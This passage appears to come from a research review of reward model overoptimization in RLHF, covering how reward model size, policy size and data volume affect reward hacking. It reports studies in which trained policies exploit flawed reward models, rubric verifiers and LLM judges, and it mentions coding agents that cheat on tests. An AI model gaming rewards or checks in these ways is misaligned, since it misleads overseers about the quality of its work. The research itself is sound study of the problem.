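Taking logarithms gives $t\,\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \log(1+2pM) + t^2\sigma^2/2$. This is the previous inequality with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, so the same choice of $t$ finishes the proof. The comparisons therefore give a second bound on the gain, which is tighter than the first when $\log(1+2pM)$ is smaller than $K$ (both are in nats).

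The paper also shows that the bound is nearly attainable. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses uses all M comparisons and reveals the full ranking of those responses, so a policy can pick the best admissible one. When both budgets are large, this achieves a gain of about σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Because log √M is half of log M, the two results differ by a factor of at most about √2. Noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model change the constants but not the form.

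### How far to optimize with a given dataset

The paper recommends a KL budget of around log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. The table assumes p = 1, which means every response is admissible for every prompt.

| Comparisons (M) | log(1+2M), in nats | Largest possible gain | Best-of-n with the same KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|
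| 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.90σ | n ≈ 5,400 |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 4.94σ | n ≈ 540,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 16.8 | 5.80σ | n ≈ 54 million |

A hundred times more data raises the limit by 27%, and another hundredfold increase raises it by 17%. The real value of p must be far below 1, since an answer that suits a question about tax law rarely suits one about poetry. The limit on gain depends only on the product of p and the number of comparisons, M, so 100,000 comparisons with p = 0.01 give the same limit as 1,000 comparisons with p = 1.

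The advice is limited because the model treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalize between similar responses, which is why people train them, but the model represents this generalization only crudely, through p.

The other limitation is that the bound levels off as K grows but never falls. In the paper's construction, the proxy is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the data, and maximizing it can't reduce average gold reward. Gold reward can fall only if the reward model is confidently wrong about responses its data do not cover. So log(pM) is better read as the distance beyond which the data can't help raise gold reward any further, rather than as a forecast of where gold reward will peak.

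### How well the law fits

To test how M, the number of preference comparisons, affects the outcome, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled responses from a fixed 4-billion-parameter policy and built 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. They then increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each trained proxy, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest average gold reward, and recorded the gain at that n.

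They fitted a + b·f(M) to the peaks, using four candidates for f. The table gives R², the share of variation each form explains, for some of the settings. "Tilting", an idealized version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, reweights the 8,192 samples by the exponential of their proxy scores.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
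| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they provide much weaker evidence for choosing between √log M and log M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the two fit almost equally well, and log M fits slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √log M fits better by a small but statistically significant margin. The two forms are hard to distinguish because they have nearly the same shape over this range. When scaled to agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise.

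The fit holds despite some departures from the theory. In the noisy condition, about a third of the labels differed from the exact ones. The gold rewards were also not normally distributed. On all four prompts the researchers inspected, the distribution had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

The experiment tests the law's shape more than its level, because a and b are free parameters. Best-of-8,192 sampling corresponds to a distance of only 8 nats. With p = 1, distance would be the tighter limit beyond about 1,500 comparisons, and the bound would predict no further growth as M increases. Growth continued past that point, which suggests that the effective p is small or that real reward models stay well below the bound. The data also can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more prompts, because both increase together, from 600 comparisons on two prompts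 to 300,000 on a thousand.

Both methods in this study only select or reweight samples from the initial policy, without training a policy. Reweighting 8,192 samples can't produce a KL divergence from the initial policy of more than about 9 nats. Reinforcement learning can go many times farther, to responses that the initial policy would almost never produce. It is not known whether the benefit of more data still grows like √log M at those distances.

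### Why more labels of the same kind may not be enough

All the comparisons in the experiments of Gao and colleagues and in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used responses from the initial policy. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue that even unlimited comparisons of this kind may not lead to the best policy. A reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the approximation that works best for the responses in the data. Once the policy produces different responses, a different approximation would be better. More comparisons of the initial policy's responses only bring the reward model closer to the original approximation.

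If this is right, more comparisons bring a reward model closer to the best compromise its size allows, and adding parameters improves that compromise. This would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models generally improve faster with data, though they did not test this explanation.

The direct remedy is to collect labels on the current policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues propose a cheaper one that reuses the old labels. It weights each old comparison by how much likelier the current policy is than the initial one to produce that pair of responses:

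$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

Repeatedly retraining the reward model during policy training, with the old preference data reweighted to match the current policy, gave better policies than standard PPO or DPO on a summarization task and a chatbot task. But the weights become extreme as the policy moves away from the one that produced the data. At a distance of 10 nats, a typical pair of the policy's own responses would need a weight of about $e^{20}$, nearly 500 million, and the old dataset would almost certainly contain no such pair. The method's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so reweighting can postpone the need for new labels but probably can't remove it.

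### The predicted gain from repeated rounds

In Gao and colleagues' retraining formula, a policy that covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with new labels and a new reward model for each, scores βd log k higher than one that covers it in a single round. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. The α term stays the same, so on their reading new labels do not reduce the errors it captures, such as selection for noise.

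The calculation rests on three assumptions:

- α and β stay the same from round to round. They might not, because a better policy's responses may be harder to tell apart.
- Distances add up. Two rounds of 25 nats each have d = 5, so together they must put the policy at d = 10, which is 100 nats and not 50.
- The fitted gold reward curve holds over the length of a single round. Its infinite slope at zero makes very short rounds look better than they can be.

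Under these assumptions, if each round stops at its own peak, every round gains the same amount, so four rounds reach four times the peak gold reward of one. That can't continue for long in practice, and the gains ran out early in the closest available test.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters. Each round collected preference labels on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed from round to round, but improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

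Reward models trained on the labels from all rounds did best, especially at KL distances between 50 and 200 nats. By the last round they had four times as much data, so their advantage combines the effects of fresher labels and more labels. A second variant used only the newest labels in each round, which kept the amount of data constant. It also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, and it avoided the first round's collapse at high KL distances. This is good evidence that fresh labels improve a reward model more than the same number of old ones.

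This isn't a clean test of the βd log k formula. The most reliable variant restarted from the initial policy each round, so distances did not accumulate across rounds. The variant that continued from the latest policy better matches the formula's assumption that they do, but its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy had already passed the peak in earlier rounds and could not recover. A proper test would stop each round before its peak, continue from there, and vary k while holding the total distance fixed. No such experiment seems to have been published.

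### Updating continuously and choosing what to label

Rounds of data collection can also be very short. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained 9-billion-parameter policies and reward models of about the same size, using a much larger reward model to simulate human choices. One setup collected all its labels on responses from the initial policy. Another retrained everything from scratch after every 25,600 labels, and a third updated both models after every 64 labels.

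The study's best algorithm also selected which responses to compare. It sampled sixteen responses to each prompt and selected the pair with the most uncertain outcome for labeling. For a question about a sentence's sentiment, that meant comparing "positive" with "Neutral" rather than "Positive" with "Positive sentiment". With fewer than 20,000 labels, the algorithm matched the win rate that the initial-policy setup reached with 200,000.

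A tenfold saving in labels may correspond to only a small improvement in quality. If returns diminish as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* suggests, increasing M from 20,000 to 200,000 raises the largest possible gain by only about 10% with p = 1. A small improvement in the policy can then match the effect of adding a very large number of ordinary labels. Such slow growth also makes extrapolation risky. Asghari and colleagues project that a million well-chosen labels would match a billion ordinary ones, but their curve for ordinary labels stops at 200,000. The theoretical bound does not cover their method, because it assumes that the pairs are chosen before any labels are seen.

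Constant relabelling did not prevent every failure. Earlier online algorithms used it but still collapsed after improving for a while. Asghari and colleagues fixed this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response, without changing the reward model. This suggests that an unstable policy update caused the collapse, so a fall in quality does not always mean the reward model is bad.

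### Preference datasets with millions of comparisons

At the largest scales, the effect of more data depends on what the reward model evaluates. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums, using votes as preferences. On tests with deliberately flawed responses, loss kept falling with more data at every size. On tests with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and code, the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of them. On tests of subjective preference, more data did not help at any size.

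Style is part of the explanation. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about level, while the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. The model learned to favor longer answers almost at once, but needed millions of comparisons to learn when voters prefer shorter ones. As it relied less on length, it agreed less with judges who like long answers.

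The best amount of preference data depended on the benchmark's judge. Wang and colleagues used checkpoints of the 72-billion-parameter model to pick the best of 256 responses. Results peaked at 0.6 million preference pairs on the AlpacaEval benchmark, whose automated judge tends to favour longer responses. On Arena-Hard, whose judge is instructed to value concision, results improved until 10 million pairs.

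Gao and colleagues' gold model labelled every comparison by the same standard, so every added label was correct by definition. Real datasets contain labelling errors. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million public preference pairs and tested an early version with 16 million. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the small, carefully checked set they had started with. Diminishing returns can't fully explain this, because performance kept rising when they filtered the same pool. A larger dataset averages out random labelling errors but not systematic ones.

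An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on only about 290,000 filtered preference pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In the final series, even a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the 70-billion-parameter model. These benchmarks measure how often a reward model picks the right response, so they don't show how reliable it would remain when a policy is heavily optimized against it.

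Liu and colleagues also compared ways of checking the labels. Having language models filter the data without human guidance raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. In a separate comparison of human methods, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it by 0.4 points. Annotators who also had written guidelines for each pair, a search engine and AI assistants raised it by 3.2 points.

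## Does a larger policy overoptimize the same reward model more?

Experiments on language models mostly suggest that a larger policy does not overoptimize the same reward model more. When researchers keep the reward model fixed and enlarge the policy, the larger policy usually gains less from training, but its true quality peaks at about the same KL distance and the reward model overestimates its improvement by about the same amount. The strongest contrary evidence comes from small agents trained on hand-written rewards, where larger networks exploited flaws that smaller ones did not. There are far fewer experiments on policy size than on reward model size.

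### One reward model, two policies

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They also repeated the reinforcement learning runs with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and saw similar results.

The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, most clearly under best-of-n. The gold reward of both policies peaked at almost the same KL distance, although Gao and colleagues had thought the larger policy might overoptimize much sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly equal for the two policies. Changing the size of the reward model, by contrast, had moved the peak a long way.

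If the larger policy gains less gold reward and the gap between proxy and gold reward is the same, its proxy reward must also have risen less, so the gap is a larger share of its proxy gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smaller policy gains 1.5 points of proxy reward and 1.0 of gold reward, while the larger one gains 1.2 and 0.7. The gap is 0.5 in both cases, but it is 33% of the smaller policy's proxy gain and 42% of the larger one's. A developer who discounted both proxy gains by 33% would slightly overestimate the larger policy's gold gain.

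If anything, the larger policy took more training steps to overoptimize. It moved a shorter KL distance in the same number of steps, so it reached the peak later. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions larger policies as a possible remedy for overoptimization, because they have more room to raise reward while staying close to the initial policy. However, with one type of generative reward model, Raychev and colleagues saw their largest policy peak earliest in training.

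Gao and colleagues call this part of their work brief and warn that they could easily have missed a trend by testing only two policy sizes. The policies differed in size by a factor of five, while the reward models in their main experiment spanned a factor of a thousand. The gold reward model was also no larger than the 6-billion-parameter policy, so it may not have detected some differences among that policy's best answers.

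### Why policy size might not matter

Gao and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on earlier work by Korbak and colleagues, which treats RLHF as Bayesian inference. With a KL penalty, ideal optimization multiplies each response's initial probability by $e^{tr}$, where $r$ is the proxy score and $t$ is the strength of optimization. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the initial policy as the prior, $e^{tr}$ as the evidence, and the trained policy as the posterior. Policy size affects only the prior. If a larger policy is just a more accurate model of the human demonstrations it learned from, it starts from a better prior but does not optimize the proxy score any more strongly.

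A better initial policy could also reduce the gain in gold reward. In the approximation from Choi and colleagues, the initial slope of gold reward is √2·ρ·σ, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold scores and σ is the spread of gold scores. Both depend on the initial policy's responses. A larger policy may write fewer bad answers, which would lower σ, and a small reward model may rank the remaining answers less accurately, which would lower ρ. If σ falls from 1 to 0.8 and ρ from 0.5 to 0.45, the initial slope falls from 0.71 to 0.51.

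The peak need not move when this happens. In the best-of-n formula, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). If a larger policy reduces α and β by the same proportion, the peak gets lower but stays at the same distance. That would match what Gao and colleagues saw, although they did not publish separate coefficients for the two policies.

Policy size could still matter under the Bayesian argument, which describes the ideal result of optimization. Real training may approach that result in different ways or stop well short of it, and a larger network could find high-reward responses that a smaller one never learns to produce. Korbak and colleagues' result also concerns policies with a KL penalty, whereas these runs had none. Gao and colleagues connect the two cases through their finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping, but some later experiments contradict that finding.

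Best-of-n avoids most of these problems because it does not train the policy. Policy size can therefore affect the outcome only through the initial policy's responses, as the Bayesian argument assumes. This makes the best-of-n result the easier of the two to interpret, but it can't show whether a larger policy would learn to exploit a reward model faster.

### Smaller gains from RLHF

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested much larger policies, training GLM models with 9 to 200 billion parameters against reward models of 32 and 200 billion parameters. They measured the average improvement on the benchmarks MATH, LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the gain fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. With the 200-billion-parameter reward model, gains also shrank as the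 policy grew.

Overoptimization could explain why a larger policy gains less, but there are other possible causes. The larger policy may have less room to improve. A policy that goes from 50% to 54.4% correct eliminates 8.8% of its errors, and one that goes from 80% to 81.9% eliminates 9.5%, so the second has arguably improved more. The reward model may also be worse at ranking a strong policy's answers, which would slow progress from the start without ever making the policy worse. Distinguishing these causes from overoptimization would take a curve of quality against KL distance for each policy size, because a single before-and-after comparison can't separate them.

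As Hou and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter policy on more than 200,000 prompts, its reward rose steadily, while its scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench improved quickly and then levelled off. This fits a mild form of overoptimization, in which quality stalls but doesn't fall. They suspect that inaccurate reward models limit the gains from RLHF, but they did not test whether quality stalls sooner for larger policies.

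They also compared reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters on the 9-billion-parameter policy. The table shows benchmark scores after PPO, with 4 or 16 responses sampled for each training prompt. The average also covers GPQA, LiveCodeBench and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Reward model | Responses per prompt | MATH | MMLU | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RLHF) | – | 48.2 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
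| 9B | 4 | 51.4 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 9B | 16 | 52.8 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.3 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

The larger reward model helped modestly on reasoning tasks, though the gain was smaller than the improvement the same reward models gave under best-of-n. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were lower with the larger reward model, but this difference may be noise. When the researchers switched to GRPO (group relative policy optimization, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt), the larger reward model did better on MMLU with 4 responses per prompt and worse with 16. The smaller reward model was clearly better on AlignBench, which tests general chat in Chinese. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have fitted the noise in its human preference data.

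Hou and colleagues also separated the effect of more prompts from that of more responses per prompt. They trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 math questions. In one series they kept all the questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. In the other they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions from an eighth of the set to all of it. With the same total amount of data, adding questions always gave better results than adding solutions per question, and the advantage was larger when the reward model had more responses to choose from. At least for math, much of the benefit of a larger preference dataset probably comes from its wider range of prompts.

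### Three policies and a weak verifier

The most informative test on recent models comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, at the data company Scale AI. They did not use a reward model trained on comparisons. Each prompt came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as "mentions when to seek emergency care", and a language model called the verifier decided whether the response met each one. The reward is

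$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier considers it met and 0 otherwise. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so a response earns their weight by avoiding them. In these datasets all the weights were positive, and the reward was simply the weighted share of criteria met. A response that satisfies criteria with weights of 5 and 2, but misses one with a weight of 3, scores 0.7.

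A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses with the same rubrics. The panel's reward was used only for evaluation, in place of the gold reward. Its members agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as human graders usually agree with each other, but they could still make some of the same errors as the verifier.

To measure exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the policy had recently learned to get credit for. They compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and calculated

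$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

over all prompts and criteria. $N_k$ is 1 if the verifier credits a criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If a policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. Because one dissenting judge is enough to clear a criterion, the measure probably understates the true share of wrong credits.

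With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier in medicine, the rate for a 7-billion-parameter policy rose from 39% to 65%. The rates for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. All three policies reached similar rewards from the verifier, but the larger ones received higher rewards from the panel. The final gap between the two rewards must therefore have been smaller for the larger policies.

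The timing of the peak doesn't suggest that larger policies fail sooner either. The panel's reward peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, step 200 for the 14-billion one and step 400 for the 32-billion one. The 32-billion run ended at step 400, so its reward might have kept rising with more training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once, so the difference between 200 and 250 steps could be chance.

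A better verifier made far more difference than policy size did. The 7-billion-parameter run was repeated with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, which agreed with the panel on 92% of medical criteria, compared with 83% for GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-OSS-120B, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its improvement.

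The exploitation rate is a flawed measure of overoptimization because it gives the proportion of new credits that are wrong, not their number. A policy that has already learned most of what the rubric legitimately rewards will earn fewer new credits, and a larger share of them may be mistakes even if exploitation isn't increasing. The rate could therefore rise similarly at every policy size. The panel's reward and the HealthBench scores are better evidence that quality stopped improving.

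The panel also applies the rubric as written, so it can't reveal faults in the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, judges given the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers on 86% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model's answers on 78%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. The experiment doesn't show whether larger policies exploit flaws in a rubric more.

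### When larger agents did worse

The main evidence that capability makes exploitation worse is older and comes from outside language modeling. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated environments, varying the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They used nine hand-written proxy rewards, each of which differed from the true objective in a known way. Some gave a goal the wrong weight, some replaced it with a different measure, and one was computed from only part of the environment.

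| Environment | True objective | Proxies tested | Proxies where larger networks lowered true reward | Of these, sudden drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Short commutes with little acceleration | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID policy | Balance of health, economic and political costs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Points scored with smooth movement | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose control | Low cost of treatment | 1 | 1 | 0 |

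In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway, and the proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Small networks learned to merge the cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, networks stopped the joining cars altogether. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. But the stopped cars never arrived, so the average commute became much longer. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a phase transition, and warn that extrapolating from smaller networks would not have predicted this one.

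The glucose result was more gradual. The proxy measured only the patient's health risk, while the true reward also included monetary costs. Larger networks lowered the risk further but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the avoided hospital visits saved.

Larger networks did not always lower true reward. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the actual game, so proxy and true reward rose together. Pan and colleagues found that other increases in capability (longer training, more precise actions and better observations) could each lower true reward too.

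The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the environments, even for trained agents that were exploiting the proxy. A reward can therefore seem reliable on ordinary behaviour and still fail when a policy is optimized against it, as a learned reward model can.

### Why hand-written and learned rewards may differ

The results of Pan and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues don't necessarily conflict. The flaw in a hand-written reward is a fixed difference between what the formula measures and what its designer cares about. Average speed, for example, is a different goal from commute time rather than a noisy estimate of it, and the policy that maximizes average speed may leave cars stranded. More comparisons can shrink a learned reward model's errors, but more data wouldn't fix the traffic formula.

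The two studies also compare policies at different points. Pan and colleagues compared agents after training. Their networks started from random weights, so there was no competent initial policy from which to measure KL distance. A larger network that reached a higher proxy reward might just have moved farther along the same curve. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL distance, which removes that difference.

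The skill needed to exploit a flaw may also matter. Exploiting the COVID proxy meant imposing restrictions before infections visibly rose, and only the larger networks learned to do this. Many flaws in a learned reward model take little skill to exploit. For example, if the reward model favors length, even a small language model can write longer answers. If the skill required is the main reason for the difference, policy size should matter more where the flaws that raise reward the most are hard to find or exploit. No experiment seems to have tested this directly with a learned reward model.

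### Larger policies with simple rewards and weak judges

Language models are also trained on hand-written rewards, and there the trend can be the opposite of the one in the traffic simulation. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models of four sizes to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. One reward depended only on the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A better one also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A separate 235-billion-parameter model then judged which responses were reward hacking.

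| Policy size | Hacking rate, form-only reward | Hacking rate, reward with answer check |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Hacking became less common as the policy grew, but with the form-only reward, 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter policy's responses were still worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning. The answer check improved average quality at all four sizes. Refusing takes no special skill, so a larger policy had no advantage in finding that flaw, which fits the explanation above.

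In a stress test by Yao and colleagues on policies of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the effect of policy size depended on the training algorithm. They rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalized everything else. As the policy grew, the hacking rate fell from 67% to 46% with the DAPO algorithm but stayed at 67–68% with RLOO. A policy-size trend found with one training method may therefore not hold with another.

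*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. A language model judged whether each solution was correct without seeing the right answer. The judges made some surprising mistakes, and one with 7 billion parameters accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

Wang tracked the increase since the start in how often the judge accepted wrong answers, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. The table gives the average step at which this "fooled fraction" reached 0.3 and the fraction's average value over steps 101 to 150.

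| Judge | Step, 0.5B policy | Step, 1.5B policy | Later value, 0.5B policy | Later value, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 14 | 17 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3B | 17 | 23 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 7B | 49 | 45 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3B | 19 | 34 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

With three of the four judges, the larger policy took longer to reach the threshold. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, it was slightly faster, but the difference was well within the margin of error. At a threshold of 0.5, the larger policy was clearly faster with that judge, so the conclusion depends on the threshold. The choice of judge mattered much more than the choice of policy. These runs don't show overoptimization in the usual sense, because accuracy on new problems never clearly improved before the judge started accepting more wrong answers.

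Comparisons of finished models are less useful because the models differ in much more than size. *SpecBench* (2026) finds a smaller reward hacking gap in more capable coding agents, though the gap never disappears. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports greater vulnerability in larger and coding-specialized models after identical training, but all three models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, so specialization and model family are more likely causes than size. In *EvilGenie* (2025), more capable Anthropic reasoning models hacked less often, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more often on ambiguous problems. A model that can solve a problem honestly gains less by cheating on it, so a falling rate on a fixed set of problems may only mean that models now cheat on harder problems instead.

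## Does the reward model's own size matter, or its size relative to the policy?

Most of the evidence suggests that the reward model's own size matters, rather than its size relative to the policy, although no published experiment settles the question and one recent set of runs fits relative size better. If its own size matters, a reward model that can safely guide today's policy through a given KL distance should do about as well with a policy ten times larger, whereas if relative size matters, developers would need to make the reward model ten times larger too.

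### Two hypotheses in one equation

Suppose overoptimization O, measured for example by the proxy–gold gap at a fixed KL distance, depends on the logarithms of both parameter counts:

$$O = a + b_r\log_{10} N_r + b_p\log_{10} N_p$$

Here $N_r$ is the size of the reward model and $N_p$ the size of the policy. The coefficient $b_r$ is the change in O from making the reward model ten times larger, and $b_p$ is the change from making the policy ten times larger. The reward model sweep by Gao and colleagues implies that $b_r$ is negative.

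If only the reward model's absolute size matters, $b_p = 0$. If only the size ratio matters, $b_p = -b_r$, and the equation reduces to $O = a + b_r\log_{10}(N_r/N_p)$. Intermediate cases are also possible, so the number to estimate is $-b_p/b_r$, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. If it is 0.5, making the policy ten times larger would cancel the benefit of making the reward model about three times larger.

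The ratio may matter because a more capable policy can find flaws in the reward model that a weaker one would miss, and can write responses too subtle for a small reward model to check. But the errors are the reward model's, so its absolute size may matter more. Two policies at the same KL distance from their starting points have undergone a similar amount of selection, so the larger one should do more harm only if its responses fall where the reward model is less accurate.

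An experiment can vary the two sizes in three simple ways:

| What varies | Slope measured | If absolute size counts | If the ratio counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | $b_r$ | O falls | O falls |
| Policy only | $b_p$ | O stays the same | O rises |
| Both, at a constant ratio | $b_r + b_p$ | O falls | O stays the same |

Enlarging only the reward model changes its absolute size and its size relative to the policy by the same factor, so the results can't show which one matters. Some evidence for the importance of relative strength has the same problem. Wang cites *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) for the view that judges become easier to hack when they are weaker than the policy. One experiment in that paper weakened a judge by switching off its written reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. This made the judge much less robust, but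 it reduced both the judge's absolute ability and its ability relative to the policy.

### What a fivefold larger policy should have done

In their policy experiment, Gao and colleagues paired each of two policies with each of two reward models. Under the ratio hypothesis, making the policy five times larger should have the same effect as making the reward model five times smaller. The last column gives the reward model that should produce the same overoptimization in the 1.2-billion-parameter policy.

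| Reward model | Policy | Size ratio | Equivalent reward model for the 1.2B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12M | 1.2B | 1:100 | 12M |
| 12M | 6B | 1:500 | 2.4M |
| 3B | 1.2B | 2.5:1 | 3B |
| 3B | 6B | 1:2 | 600M |

The larger policy is five times the size of the smaller one, which is 0.7 of a tenfold step, and the reward model sweep covered three such steps. The ratio hypothesis therefore predicts that the larger policy will raise β, the coefficient that bends the gold reward curve downwards, by nearly a quarter of its change across the sweep. That should be easy to see under reinforcement learning. As an example with invented numbers, suppose α is 1 and β falls from 0.30 for the smallest reward model to 0.21 for the largest. Gold reward against the 12-million-parameter reward model would then peak at a KL distance of about 163 nats for the smaller policy and about 100 for the larger. The measured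 peaks for the two policies were at almost the same KL distance.

Taken literally, the ratio hypothesis implies that a 12-million-parameter reward model should work only as well for the 6-billion-parameter policy as a 2.4-million-parameter one would for the smaller policy. Reward models below 3 million parameters predicted the gold preferences barely better than chance, so the larger policy should have gained almost nothing. It did gain less than the smaller policy, but its gold reward still rose to a peak at the usual distance.

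A weaker version of the ratio hypothesis is that overoptimization becomes a problem only when the policy is larger than its reward model. The 3-billion-parameter reward model provides a test, because it is larger than one policy and smaller than the other. The results were similar to those with the 12-million-parameter reward model, with no sign of a threshold where the policy and reward model are the same size.

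Two policy sizes are too few to rule out a small effect, such as $-b_p/b_r = 0.2$, but a value of 1 should have been easy to see. Mahmoud and colleagues saw exploitation rise similarly in policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which also suggests that $b_p$ is small. Hou and colleagues saw smaller gains in larger policies, but this fits either hypothesis, because a better policy has less to gain anyway.

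### Pairs chosen to separate the two

Wang designed an experiment specifically for this question, though with language-model judges that had no training as reward models. The study measures relative strength by skill as well as by size. A judge's skill is its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. A policy's skill is the share of test problems it solves. The capability gap is the difference between the two on a log-odds scale:

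$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \log\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}}$$

If relative strength matters most, a policy should take longer to fool a judge that is stronger relative to it. Before running most of the experiment, Wang picked two pairs of runs in which the judge that was stronger relative to its policy was the weaker of the two judges in absolute terms.

In one pair, a 3-billion-parameter judge was used with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy (gap 2.40), and a 7-billion-parameter judge with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy (gap 1.49). The 3-billion-parameter judge was stronger relative to its policy in both skill and size. But its policy reached the threshold for fooling it after 17 steps, compared with 45 for the 7-billion-parameter judge, and later fooled it about twice as thoroughly. In the other pair, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge also failed sooner than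 a 3-billion-parameter one, despite having the larger gap.

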